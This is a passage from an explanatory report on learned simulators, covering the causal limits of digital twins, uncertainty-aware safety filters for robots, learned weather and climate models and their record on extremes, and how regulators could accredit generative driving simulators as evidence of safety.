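No amount of data on treated and untreated groups can establish how many patients a treatment harms. Suppose a health score averages 6 with a treatment and 5 without it, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Laudy compares two simulators that reproduce these figures exactly, so observable outcomes cannot distinguish them. In one, patients who do well with the treatment also tend to do well without it (correlation 0.9), and 87% of patients benefit while 13% are worse off. In the other, the correlation is −0.5, and 61% benefit while 39% are worse off.

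Laudy gives a possible range of 60% to 100% for the share of patients who benefit, but this range holds only if the two scores jointly follow a bell curve. Without that assumption, the share could be as low as about 20%. It can't be lower, because about 60% of scores with the treatment exceed 5.5 and only about 40% of scores without it do. The other 80% of patients could all be worse off, as long as their losses are small enough and the others' gains large enough to keep the average gain at 1 point. A statement that "the twin shows this patient will benefit" therefore relies partly on an assumption built into the simulator, however well the twin has predicted other patients' outcomes.

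Laudy recommends reporting the full range alongside the simulator's figure, and varying the assumed correlation to show how much the result depends on it. The framework is a proposal and has no results from patients yet. Laudy discusses large language models as a possible basis for such twins but expects them to do poorly on biological outcomes, and notes that none has passed all the levels for a specific causal question.

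### Detecting unfamiliar cases and refusing to answer

If a simulator can't be right everywhere, users should at least be able to tell when to ignore it. The software could then report that a case is outside the model's range, or a robot could switch to a safer action. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents such a system, called UNISafe. It checks each action a policy proposes and switches to a backup policy if a learned safety score for the predicted next state is too low.

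A safety score based only on the world model can make a dangerous action look safe. In one example, no car in the training data entered a certain forbidden area. When the simulated car drove into that area, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place outside. UNISafe therefore counts a prediction as unsafe if the models in an ensemble disagree too much about it. The disagreement measure excludes randomness that all the models predict, so an action doesn't count as unfamiliar just because its outcome is known to be partly random.

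Seo and colleagues tested the system on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table gives the results, in percent, from 1,000 starting positions.

| Safety filter | Success | Failure | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 |
| World model only | 68 | 30 | 1 |
| UNISafe | 72 | 20 | 8 |
| UNISafe, with chance counted as uncertainty | 54 | 18 | 28 |

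UNISafe halved the failure rate, but its backup policy took over in 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the filter based on the world model alone. When the team counted randomness as uncertainty too, the failure rate fell by another two percentage points, but the robot left more than a quarter of its attempts unfinished.

The threshold for "too much disagreement" comes from split conformal calibration on recordings like those used for training. This guarantees that most familiar situations stay below the threshold, which limits false alarms, but not that unfamiliar situations exceed it, because the calibration data contain none. In a test with a simulated car, the filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states with the calibrated threshold and only 43% when the team raised it by 0.3.

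Disagreement is also less reliable over long rollouts. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that rollouts from the type of model Dreamer uses tend to drift back towards situations common in the training data. Disagreement then falls even though the rollout is moving further from reality. A warning system that checks only the last step of a rollout could therefore give no warning when the prediction is at its worst.

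#### When the rules have changed

An ensemble can miss a change in the system's dynamics. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The scene and the actions were familiar, so the ensemble's members disagreed no more inside the zone than outside it. UNISafe did not react, and the car hit an obstacle.

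Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the encoder infers from the next observation. This error jumped as soon as the car entered the slippery zone. Their filter draws a circle around the next predicted latent state, with a radius based on recent errors, and uses the worst safety score inside the circle. As the errors rose, the circle grew, and the backup policy steered the car away in time.

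The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, a version of conformal calibration that keeps adjusting itself. The user chooses a target *α* for the share of errors that may exceed the radius. After each step, the method updates its working level by

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

where err is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and *λ* sets the speed of adjustment. A lower level means a larger radius. Cao and Bansal use *α* = 0.2 and *λ* = 0.05, so each miss lowers the level by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01.

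In another test, a real robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The team replayed recorded movements that had failed and counted how many succeeded with each filter. When the model received outdated camera images, twice as many succeeded with the team's filter as with the best competing one. Their method reacts to errors, so it can help only after at least one bad prediction. That is acceptable when a tomato is about to slide off a dustpan, but less so on black ice, where a vehicle is already skidding by the time the first error occurs.

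#### What the guarantees still cover

Ordinary conformal calibration relies on exchangeability, so its error limits can hold less often when the mix of cases changes. The earlier error limit held for 97% of encounters on dry roads and 60% on wet ones, or 90% overall. In a month when 70% of encounters happen on wet roads, it holds only 71% of the time, although neither the model nor the roads have changed. If a new kind of situation appears, such as ice, the old recordings can't show how often the limit will hold.

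The adaptive version needs no such assumption, but it guarantees less. It ensures that over *T* steps, the share of misses differs from *α* by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)+\lambda}{T\lambda}$$

With Cao and Bansal's settings, this is 17/*T*. After 170 steps, or about 11 seconds at the real robot's 15 steps per second, up to 30% of the predictions can be misses. The guarantee covers only the average over time, so if a car spent 165 of those steps on a dry road and 5 on ice, all 5 predictions on the ice could be misses without violating it.

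Their filter also limits how large the circle can grow, since otherwise it would include latent states that make no physical sense. To choose the maximum, Cao and Bansal return to ordinary calibration, which assumes exchangeability. For the real robot, the combined guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 75%, the share of errors exceeding the radius is at most 45% plus 17/*T*. They acknowledge that even this may not hold if the calibration data didn't include the filter's own rescue actions. The experiments are much better evidence for the method than the guarantee is.

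Software can also use the observed errors to update the model. *AdaJEPA* (2026) makes one small update each time the planner chooses a new plan. This nearly doubled the success rate for pushing objects with unfamiliar shapes and restored planning in a maze after the dynamics had changed, but it slowed decisions. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026) extends such tests to changes in mass and damping. Such updates help an agent that acts and observes continuously, but they are of little use for projecting the effect of an untried policy, because there are no observations to learn from.

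None of these checks detects confounding. The training data for the model that can't detect ice includes thousands of hard stops, so they don't register as unfamiliar. The members of an ensemble would agree on a crash rate of 2.6%, and new recordings will keep matching that rate as long as people do the driving. The errors appear only when someone acts on the projection and the cars start to brake hard on ice.

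## The record of learned simulators in weather and climate

Learned weather models have been tested more than any other learned simulators. Most forecasts cover no more than two weeks, so they can soon be checked against measurements from thousands of weather stations. They can also be compared with forecasts for the same days from physics-based models, which forecasting centres have refined for decades. But weather models take no actions as input, so a good score is evidence that a model can forecast, not that it could project the effects of an intervention. Climate projections do depend on people's decisions, such as how much carbon dioxide to emit, but their outcomes can't be observed until decades later.

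### Learning from reanalysis

Most learned weather models train on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather on a regular grid, and the standard one is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF produced it by running a physics model through past decades and correcting it with observations by data assimilation, much as a digital twin does. *Learning from nature* (2025) explains that the physics model fills the gaps between sparse observations, and that a network trained on the result learns the physical relationships in it. A learned weather model may therefore have learned partly from equations of motion even if it contains none. It can also inherit the physics model's errors.

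Learned weather models are usually trained to predict the next global state from the present one. The step is often 6 to 24 hours, and the training data cover about 40 years (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, 2026). A longer forecast is a rollout of these steps and runs very fast. The model introduced in *GraphCast* (2022) produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and outperformed the most accurate operational single-run systems on 90% of 1,380 targets.

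GraphCast and similar models were trained to minimize squared error, so, like most JEPAs, they predict an average of the possible futures. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 30 °C or 40 °C, they learn to forecast 35 °C.

Newer models produce an ensemble of possible futures instead. Many of them train on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which for *M* ensemble members *xⱼ* and an outcome *y* is

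$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\frac1M\sum_{j}|x_j-y|-\frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{j\neq l}|x_j-x_l|$$

Lower scores are better. The first term raises the score when members are far from the outcome, and the second lowers it when members differ from each other. In the example, an ensemble whose members are all at 35 °C scores 5. If each member is 30 °C or 40 °C at random, the expected score is 2.5, so training now favours the realistic ensemble.

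*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's latest model, which produces 64-member ensemble forecasts that run for 15 days in six-hour steps. At each step, the network receives the two preceding six-hour windows and a random noise vector that differs from member to member. Other ensemble models, such as Google DeepMind's GenCast, use diffusion.

### Forecasting from raw observations

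Models trained on reanalysis usually still need a physics model to run, because their starting state comes from a forecasting centre's data assimilation, which uses one. Learning directly from observations removes this dependence and is the closest weather equivalent to learning from a car's sensors. It could also draw on more data, since Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026) of ECMWF estimate in *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* that ERA5 uses less than 5% of available observations.

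Aardvark Weather, published in 2025, starts its forecasts from raw observations, but its developers used reanalysis to train it. ECMWF's GraphDOP (2024) does not use reanalysis. Its inputs and outputs are all observations, such as satellite brightness temperatures and station readings.

Like many world models, GraphDOP has an encoder, a dynamics model and a decoder. According to *AI-DOP*, an ECMWF newsletter article by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, the encoder turns 12 hours of observations into a latent state with 1,024 numbers at each point of a roughly 1-degree grid. The dynamics model advances this state in three-hour steps, and the decoder predicts what each instrument will measure over the next 12 hours. To forecast further ahead, GraphDOP feeds the predicted observations back into the encoder.

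Two results suggest that GraphDOP has learned something about the atmosphere and its instruments beyond the raw readings. It can produce wind maps for regions without wind observations, so it must infer wind from other measurements. Satellite readings depend on the viewing angle, which distorts them towards the edge of the satellite's view. When the ECMWF team set this angle to zero in the input, the distortion disappeared from the predictions.

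The newsletter compares GraphDOP with ECMWF's physics model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), for June 2022. The results below are for the northern hemisphere outside the tropics and use real observations as the reference.

| Quantity | Short range | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 m above ground | GraphDOP ahead (error of 1.8 K against 2.4 K at first) | Equal by day 4 |
| Wind 10 m above ground | GraphDOP ahead | GraphDOP ahead to day 10 |
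| Temperature, wind and pressure patterns higher up | About equal for 24–36 hours | IFS ahead |

Some of GraphDOP's lead over the IFS near the ground probably comes from local calibration. GraphDOP trains on station readings, while the IFS predicts averages over grid cells, which forecasters often correct for local conditions. One summer month is also a small sample, and GraphDOP's errors were higher in winter. Boucher and colleagues attribute this to less predictable weather and a lack of observations, such as snow measurements.

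Results higher in the atmosphere are a harder test of the learned dynamics, and errors there still grow faster than in the IFS. *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasts of satellite images. Its best learned model, which also received reanalysis data, outperformed a physics model for about six hours and then fell behind.

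By April 2026, a GraphDOP prototype was running daily and delivering forecasts ten minutes after the observation cut-off. Boucher and colleagues report promising first results from a successor, AIFS-DOP, particularly in slowing the growth of errors. A working service also has to cope when a satellite fails or is replaced, which changes the model's input even in ordinary weather.

### Operational forecasts in late 2026

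ECMWF has run its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) as a full operational service since 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). ECMWF trains it on reanalysis and on its own later analyses, which estimate the current state of the atmosphere. Version 2, which includes a single forecast and an ensemble, went live on 12 May 2026. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that its wave-height errors are about 10% lower than those of the newest IFS.

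WeatherNext 3 combines analyses with raw data. It takes in satellite images every hour and trains partly on readings from weather stations. The table gives the reduction in CRPS that its developers report.

| WeatherNext 3 compared with | Quantity | Lead time | Reduction in CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's physics ensemble | Temperature at unseen stations | Short | Up to 40% |
| WeatherNext 2 | Temperature at unseen stations | Short | Up to 30% |
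| WeatherNext 2 | Weather higher up | Medium range | About 5% |
| AIFS ensemble, version 2 | Weather higher up | First week | About 10% |

The 5% gain over WeatherNext 2 is equivalent to forecasting about six hours further ahead at the same accuracy. The comparison with AIFS covers only six weeks, from 1 July to 11 August 2026, and scores each model against a slightly different version of ECMWF's analysis. Gear Live (2026) reports that WeatherNext 3 also leads a live ranking by an outside company, Brightband, which scores models against observations as each forecast period ends.

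The size of a measured improvement can depend considerably on the reference data. Rasp and colleagues found that, at short lead times, WeatherNext 3's rain forecasts had a CRPS up to 60% lower than that of earlier global ensembles when measured against a satellite product, 30% lower against US radar and 10% lower against rain gauges. The satellite product was also one of the model's training targets, so the gauge result is more independent evidence.

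The US weather agency NOAA introduced its own learned models in December 2025. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes the single-forecast model as an emulator of NOAA's physics model, built by fine-tuning a Google DeepMind model. The learned ensemble has 31 members and uses 9% of the computing power of the physics ensemble, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). In early results, it extends useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours. A 62-member combination of the learned and physics ensembles consistently outperformed both, which suggests that learned and physics models make partly different errors.

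Learned models' advantage over physics-based models can fade at longer forecast ranges. In *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026), the ATLAS models outperformed ECMWF's physics ensemble on most quantities out to 15 days. But their advantage in forecasting the height of the 500 hPa pressure level, a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns, had mostly disappeared after about 12 days.

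AIFS also lost accuracy because of a change in its input data, rather than unusual weather. In May 2026, ECMWF changed the physics system that produces the starting states for AIFS. When Clare and colleagues gave the new states to the old version of AIFS, its errors in near-ground temperature rose by up to 20%. Fine-tuning on experimental data from the new system fixed this, apart from a small loss of accuracy in the Arctic. The failure resembles that of the robot planners that stopped working when the background changed colour, except that engineers knew about this change in advance and could prepare data for it.

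### Storms and records beyond the training data

Routine scores mostly reflect ordinary days. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation directly in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* A gray swan is a physically possible event too rare to appear in the training data. The team trained several versions of FourCastNet, an early learned weather model, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version used all the data, and another excluded all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones. Two more excluded those storms from one basin each, the North Atlantic and the western Pacific.

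All the versions of FourCastNet were about equally accurate on global weather, so their routine scores did not reveal that the version trained without strong storms anywhere could not accurately forecast the Category 5 storms of 2018 to 2023. The versions trained without strong storms in just one ocean basin still had some skill at forecasting them there. FourCastNet could evidently transfer what it had learned from strong storms in other basins, but it could not extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones.

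A second test compared learned and physics-based forecasts of record-breaking weather. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues took local records for heat, cold and wind from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017, then examined forecasts of later events that broke them. GraphCast and two other learned models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, underestimated both how often records were broken and by how much. The underestimates were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast did better. Zhang's team concluded that learned models have a structural limit when they extrapolate.

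#### The 2026 replies

Two teams replied in October 2026 that the test was partly unfair, because the learned models predict the average of the possible outcomes, while the physics forecast simulates one of them. Even a perfect forecast of the average is too mild on days selected for being extreme. Suppose the predictable part of a day's temperature has a standard deviation of 2 °C and the unpredictable part 1 °C, both following a bell curve. For days that turn out 5 °C above normal, a perfect forecast of the average predicts 4 °C above normal on average, and for days 10 °C above normal, it predicts 8 °C. The average error doubles from 1 °C to 2 °C without any flaw in the model.

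The fairer comparison is between ensembles. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, compared four learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble on land in 2022, using ERA5 records from 1979 to 2021. Their main score applies the CRPS only to the part of the forecast distribution *F* beyond a threshold *u*, such as the old record:

$$\int_u^\infty\big[F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big]^2dz$$

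The score covers every day, so missed records and false alarms both make it worse. Lower scores are better, and the table shows how much lower the learned ensembles scored on heat, with ERA5 as the reference.

| Threshold | 2 days ahead | 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The old record | 18.0–34.4% | 1.9–10.1% |
| Two standard deviations beyond it | 55.1–61.7% | 26.0–45.8% |

These figures are evidence against a general failure beyond local records, but they are weaker evidence about extreme heat than they appear. Only 28 cases in the sample went two standard deviations beyond the old heat record, and some may belong to the same heatwave. For WeatherNext 2 at two days, about 99% of the improvement at the old record came from occasions when no record was broken. Fewer false alarms are useful, but they don't show that the model predicts real records better. In the 28 most extreme cases, its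 ordinary CRPS was 17.9% worse than the physics ensemble's. It did better on cold records broken by the same margin, where its threshold score was 0.379 K, about half the physics ensemble's 0.737 K.

The results also depend on the reference data. When Van Velthoven and colleagues replaced ERA5 with ECMWF's operational analysis, the three ensembles trained only on ERA5 had an ordinary CRPS for temperature 43% to 61% higher than the physics ensemble's at two days. They also generally lost their advantage at the old heat record. WeatherNext 2, which Google had fine-tuned on the operational analysis, had a CRPS 30.6% lower than the physics ensemble's. Models seem to score best against the kind of data they were trained on, so neither comparison is neutral.

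In the other reply, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast on heat in 2022. They used the operational analysis as the reference and confirmed the results with station observations. For events above the local 99th percentile, the learned ensembles' advantage over the physics ensemble fell from about 30% at 12 hours to 14–18% at five days.

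They also counted the records that were hotter than every member of an ensemble. The physics ensemble missed 39% to 45% of records this way, depending on the lead time, and WeatherNext 2 missed 9% to 17%. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's misses to 9% to 16%. Much of its problem was therefore too little spread, which forecasters can fix without a learned model. The learned ensembles still did better than the corrected physics ensemble on scores that also penalise false alarms.

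The evidence on wind and storms is less consistent. One of Van Velthoven's four ensembles, a small version of GenCast, did 29.1% worse than the physics ensemble on wind records two days ahead. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted storm tracks better overall but did worse on rare sudden turns. By contrast, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examined 178 tropical cyclones and found that two operational learned models outperformed ECMWF's physics ensemble by a larger relative margin near cyclones than globally.

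These results do not overturn the experiment that trained FourCastNet without strong storms. As Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge, a heat record in one place may resemble weather that a global model has learned from elsewhere. FourCastNet could also transfer between regions, but it failed when the training data contained nothing comparable from any region. The 2022 comparisons did not recreate that condition. The new ensembles may handle it better than FourCastNet did, but testing this would require retraining them without strong storms.

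### The missing butterfly effect

In the atmosphere, small disturbances grow fastest. An error in a single thunderstorm can spread to larger scales within a day or two, so each further improvement in the starting estimate extends the forecast by less. This is the butterfly effect in the strict sense. It limits forecasts more severely than the simple chaos of the Lorenz system, in which each tenfold improvement in the starting estimate adds the same amount of time to the forecast.

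In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig found that Pangu-Weather did not reproduce this effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute its absence to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They continuously ran each of Pangu-Weather's four networks, which have different time steps. The network with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and tiny errors grew slowly. Tiny errors grew much faster in the network with one-hour steps, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

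The one-hour network also takes 24 times as many steps, so accumulated model error could explain some of its lost accuracy. A second experiment helps separate the two causes. The team trained 12 networks of the same design on a version of the Lorenz-96 system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Tiny errors did not grow rapidly in networks trained only on the slow variables, even at the shortest time step. They did grow rapidly when the training data included the fast variables and the shortest steps, but the forecast error for the slow variables was then about seven times that of a network trained on slow variables with long steps.

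Learned weather models may succeed because they learn the average effect of small-scale processes on large-scale weather without reproducing the rapid growth of small-scale errors. The system they have learned is smoother than the real atmosphere. A network trained to run ERA5 weather backwards stayed accurate for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days for the forward version. A physics model run backwards breaks down quickly because friction and mixing, when reversed, magnify every error.

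Later models have not clearly fixed this. Selz and Craig's 2026 follow-up found the effect missing from models including GenCast and NeuralGCM. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined the ensembles of four recent models from a single starting date. At scales of thousands of kilometres, the spread grew realistically. At about 400 km, GenCast, AIFS and FourCastNet 3 started with as much spread as the physics ensemble, which left little room for growth. NeuralGCM started with less than a tenth as much, but its spread did not grow as expected.

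The lack of a butterfly effect in a learned model may do little harm to daily forecasts, since learned and physics models behave similarly when the starting errors are as large as usual. It matters more for estimating, for example, how many extra days of forecast a better satellite network would provide. The learned model would probably overestimate the gain, even if its daily scores were excellent.

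### From weather to climate

A climate model has to predict how weather statistics change when conditions such as the carbon dioxide level change. The new conditions may have no precedent in the observations, and people have to use the projection before they can check it against the outcome.

Climate emulators are learned models that simulate years or decades of climate under given conditions, such as sea temperatures. They train on reanalysis or on the output of physics-based climate models. ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, reproduces the global temperature trend of the past 80 years. This is a real test of its stability, but the sea temperatures it receives as input already contain much of the warming. Its developers, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2025), found that its responses to separate changes in sea temperature and carbon dioxide were not entirely realistic. The two have risen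 together in the historical record, so the data provide little basis for separating their effects. Similarly, when drivers brake hard mainly on dry roads, it is hard to tell the effect of braking from that of the road surface.

Scientists can run the missing experiments in a physics-based model. For example, they can double the carbon dioxide while keeping sea temperatures fixed, then train an emulator on some of the runs and test it on others. This shows whether the emulator matches the physics model in new conditions, but any error in the physics model's response to carbon dioxide carries over to the emulator. The match may also depend on what the training data leave out. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that emulators trained on coarsened output can closely reproduce key climate statistics, but that simple learned models with missing variables have failed to reproduce the response to changed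 conditions.

#### Hybrid models

Hybrid models keep some of the physics. In Google's NeuralGCM, equations of motion govern the large-scale flow, and a network learns the effects of processes too small for the grid to resolve, such as those in clouds. One measurable benefit of this design is that NeuralGCM was the only one of the four models Chen and colleagues examined that reproduced the expected transfer of energy from small to large scales.

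The learned part of NeuralGCM may not apply in a warmer world, although the equations for the flow still do. This matters a great deal for projection because the learned part handles clouds, a major source of uncertainty about future warming. The model's developers, Kochkov and colleagues (2024), report that it can track climate measures for several decades when given the sea temperatures, but that it does not extrapolate to climates very different from today's.

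One partial check is to train a model on cooler years and test it on the warmest ones. Another is to test whether it conserves energy and water over long runs. A model that fails either test is a poor candidate for projection, but one that passes both could still respond wrongly to a climate several degrees warmer.

#### Destination Earth

The European Union's Destination Earth programme relies more heavily on physics. ECMWF leads the work on its two main digital twins, one for extreme weather and one for adapting to climate change. Both are built around physics-based models with grid cells a few kilometres wide, much smaller than those in most global climate models. Learned components mainly make the system faster, for example by emulating the physics models so that users can explore more possible outcomes.

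The twin for extreme weather starts from current observations and forecasts the next few days, so users can soon compare its forecasts with the actual weather. The climate twin projects decades ahead. Scientists can compare its simulations of recent decades with observations, but they can't use new measurements to correct a projection for 2040 until that year approaches. A finer grid lets the model represent storms and mountains more directly. Users can also ask how a past heatwave would have unfolded in a warmer climate, but they can't check this counterfactual against observations.

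## Deciding when a simulated result counts as evidence

A carmaker shouldn't wait for real crashes to confirm its simulator, so an authority, or at least the company's own safety team, has to accept simulated results in place of some real ones before the software goes on the road. Engineers have an established procedure for deciding when to accept results from conventional simulators, but it doesn't carry over easily to learned ones.

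### How engineers accredit a conventional simulator

The procedure starts with verification and validation, the same checks of code and accuracy that a digital twin needs. It ends with accreditation, the decision to accept the simulator for one stated use. The body that will rely on the results usually makes this decision.

Suppose engineers want to show by simulation that a car stops in time behind a cyclist. A stop from 10 m/s at 5.9 m/s² should take 8.5 m. If the program calculates the car's movement in each step from its speed at the start of that step, steps of 0.1 s add about 0.5 m to the distance, and steps of 0.01 s add about 0.05 m. Verification can find this error without a real car. A sensitivity analysis then identifies the inputs that matter most. With 10% less deceleration, the car needs another 0.9 m, so the engineers should measure the brakes carefully. For validation, they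 brake the real car on a test track and check whether the distances agree within a tolerance they chose in advance.

An authority might then accredit the simulator for stops on dry asphalt from up to 50 km/h. The accreditation covers only those conditions, so the company can't use it later to get approval for driving in snow, even if the simulator can produce a stopping distance for snow.

### Why a generative simulator upsets the procedure

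In conventional testing, engineers have good reason to trust the simulator more than the software they test in it. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) argues that a generative world model reverses this, because the simulator is now an unproven learned system. Engineers can compare a physics simulator's tyre model with tyre measurements and its camera model with recorded images, but a video generator has no separate tyre model to check. Verification can show that the code runs the network as designed, but there are no equations for braking to check the network's weights against.

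Validation is also harder, because the model may generate an overtaking manoeuvre that no car ever carried out at that junction, leaving no recording to compare it with. Robotics laboratories have measured the gap between simulation and reality by running the same policies in a learned simulator and on a real robot, so Oefinger and colleagues overstate the problem when they call this gap immeasurable. But such measurements cover only the actions the robot carried out, and a new policy may choose others. The problem is smaller for simulators that reconstruct one recorded scene, because engineers can at least check the simulated images against the recording.

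### The admissibility ladder

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence for a generative simulator. They take two principles from conventional practice. A simulator needs only enough fidelity for its stated use, and its users must declare the conditions in which it works. For a learned model, the fidelity that matters is how the simulated world reacts to the tested policy's actions. The conditions in which the model works depend on its training data, so engineers have to find them statistically instead of setting them by design.

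| Level | What users may claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | The world looks plausible | Visual quality and stability over time |
| L1: action-robust | Different actions lead to correspondingly different rollouts | Agreement between commanded and generated movements |
| L2: envelope-declared | Results are valid within stated conditions and up to a stated horizon | Checks against real behaviour, a limit on drift, and detection and refusal of unfamiliar inputs |
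| L3: failure-attributable | A failure can be traced to the simulator or to the policy | Known signs of simulator failure and a method for telling the two apart |
| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Success in simulation predicts success in reality, within the stated conditions | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes |

Each level requires all the levels below it, and simulated results count as evidence of safety only at L4. As an example of L3, suppose the simulated car hits the cyclist. The software may have braked too late, or the cyclist may have jumped two metres sideways between frames. If the company can't tell which happened, it could spend weeks fixing software that works, or dismiss a real fault as a simulator glitch.

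A simulator at L2 should return no result for events that its makers have never recorded. This would rule out some of the most advertised uses of these models, such as Waymo's simulated elephant on the road. Engineers could still use such simulations to get ideas for real tests.

L4 seems too lenient for approving a product. The earlier comparison of simulated and real success rates showed that simulated rates can be 30 points too high even when the correlation is 0.99. An authority deciding whether a car is safe enough would also need a measured limit on that bias.

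#### The test of Vista and Epona

Oefinger and colleagues tested the lower levels on two driving models with public weights, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. They used 400 clips from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, with 50 for each of eight manoeuvres such as turning or stopping. Each model received a commanded path and generated a video. A separate network then estimated the car's manoeuvre and path from the video. On real clips, this network's path estimates were off by 0.77 m on average, so differences much smaller than that mean little.

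| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet video distance (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Version more sensitive to motion errors (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Realism of the paths as a group (lower is better) | 2.72 | 2.59 |
| Share of clips showing the commanded manoeuvre | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Share of clips ending within 3 m of the commanded end point | 0.08 | 0.28 |
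| Longest horizon with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produces better-looking video, but Epona follows commands better, so a company that chose its simulator by visual quality would pick the wrong one. Vista's lead in Fréchet video distance is only 5%, though its lead is larger on the version of the metric that is more sensitive to motion errors. This one comparison shows that good visual quality doesn't guarantee responsiveness to commands, but it can't show how often the two diverge.

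Both models pass L1, which requires only that the share of correct manoeuvres be significantly above the 1 in 8 expected by chance. Vista passes even though two thirds of its clips show the wrong manoeuvre. Both models are poor at starting and stopping, which are essential for testing a car behind a cyclist.

These horizons allow larger errors than the 1.8 m limit suggests, because the limit applies to the average error over the whole path. Oefinger and colleagues chose 1.8 m because it is half the width of a US lane, so that a car within this limit would stay in its lane. Epona's average error grew roughly in a straight line, by 0.53 m for every second of rollout, which means the error at the end of the path is about twice the average. After 3.2 s it is about 3.4 m, nearly a full lane width. Some of this error may be along the road instead of across it, but a test of whether the car passes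 the cyclist safely would need a shorter horizon.

The team did not test whether the simulated reactions matched measured physics, or whether either model could detect and refuse unfamiliar inputs. Neither model therefore reached L2. The horizons describe how long the car follows its command and don't measure how long the simulated world stays realistic. The team gathered no evidence for L3 or L4, and it used fixed commands instead of running driving software in closed loop. The comparison was slightly uneven because the Vista clips came from an earlier benchmark, while the team generated Epona's clips through its own adapter.

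### What 10,000 runs without a failure prove

Suppose a driving policy completes 10,000 independent simulated trips without a crash. If the probability of a crash on each simulated trip is *p*, the probability of seeing none is (1 − *p*) to the power 10,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{10{,}000}=0.03\%$$

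This is a bound on crashes in the simulator. To get from there to the road, let *r* be the share of real crashes that the simulator would reproduce. The real crash rate is then at most

$$p_{\text{real}}\le\frac{0.03\%}{r}$$

If the simulator reproduces half of all real crashes, the bound doubles to 0.06%. If it reproduces a tenth, the bound is 0.3%. If nobody knows this fraction, *r*, it could be close to zero, so the 10,000 trips give no bound on the real crash rate, and neither would ten million more in the same simulator.

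Engineers can estimate *r* by recreating known real crashes in the simulator. If it reproduces 10 out of 20, the best estimate is 50%, but the 95% lower bound is only about 30%. Using that lower bound raises the bound on the real crash rate to about 0.10%. Confidence in the result falls to 90%, because either of the two bounds could be wrong. The estimate also applies only to crashes like the 20 known ones. According to safety guidance from the University of York, simulation can test whether a car copes with conditions already known to be dangerous, but is less suited to showing that it copes with unknown ones, so some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary.

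The trips also have to be independent and representative of real driving. If the 10,000 trips consist of 100 slight variations on each of 100 scenes, and the scene determines whether the car crashes, they provide no more information than 100 trips, and the bound rises to 3%. *WM-Cov* (2026), which proposes a way to judge whether generated driving tests are sufficient, faces this problem when one random seed produces many road users and events. It also notes that claims about when to stop testing are weak if the simulator can't report which prompt, seed, route and driving software produced each run. The paper tests its step for rejecting misleading generated events against increasing numbers of them, but it doesn't measure how common they are in any deployed model.

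The same arithmetic explains why companies want to use simulators. To show that fatal crashes occur less than once in 100 million km, a car would have to drive 300 million km without one. Baidu requires 700,000 km of supervised driving for each new software version. If no failures occurred over that distance, it would show only that they occur less than about once in 230,000 km.

### What regulators accept

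Regulators already accept some simulated evidence, under conditions that mostly suit conventional simulators.

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Main condition for simulated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulations 152, 157 and 171, on driver assistance and lane keeping | In force | Agreement with physical tests |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles | In force | A credibility assessment that sets limits on use |
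| UN Regulation 185, on automated driving systems | Objection period still open | Sufficient coverage by virtual, track and road tests together |
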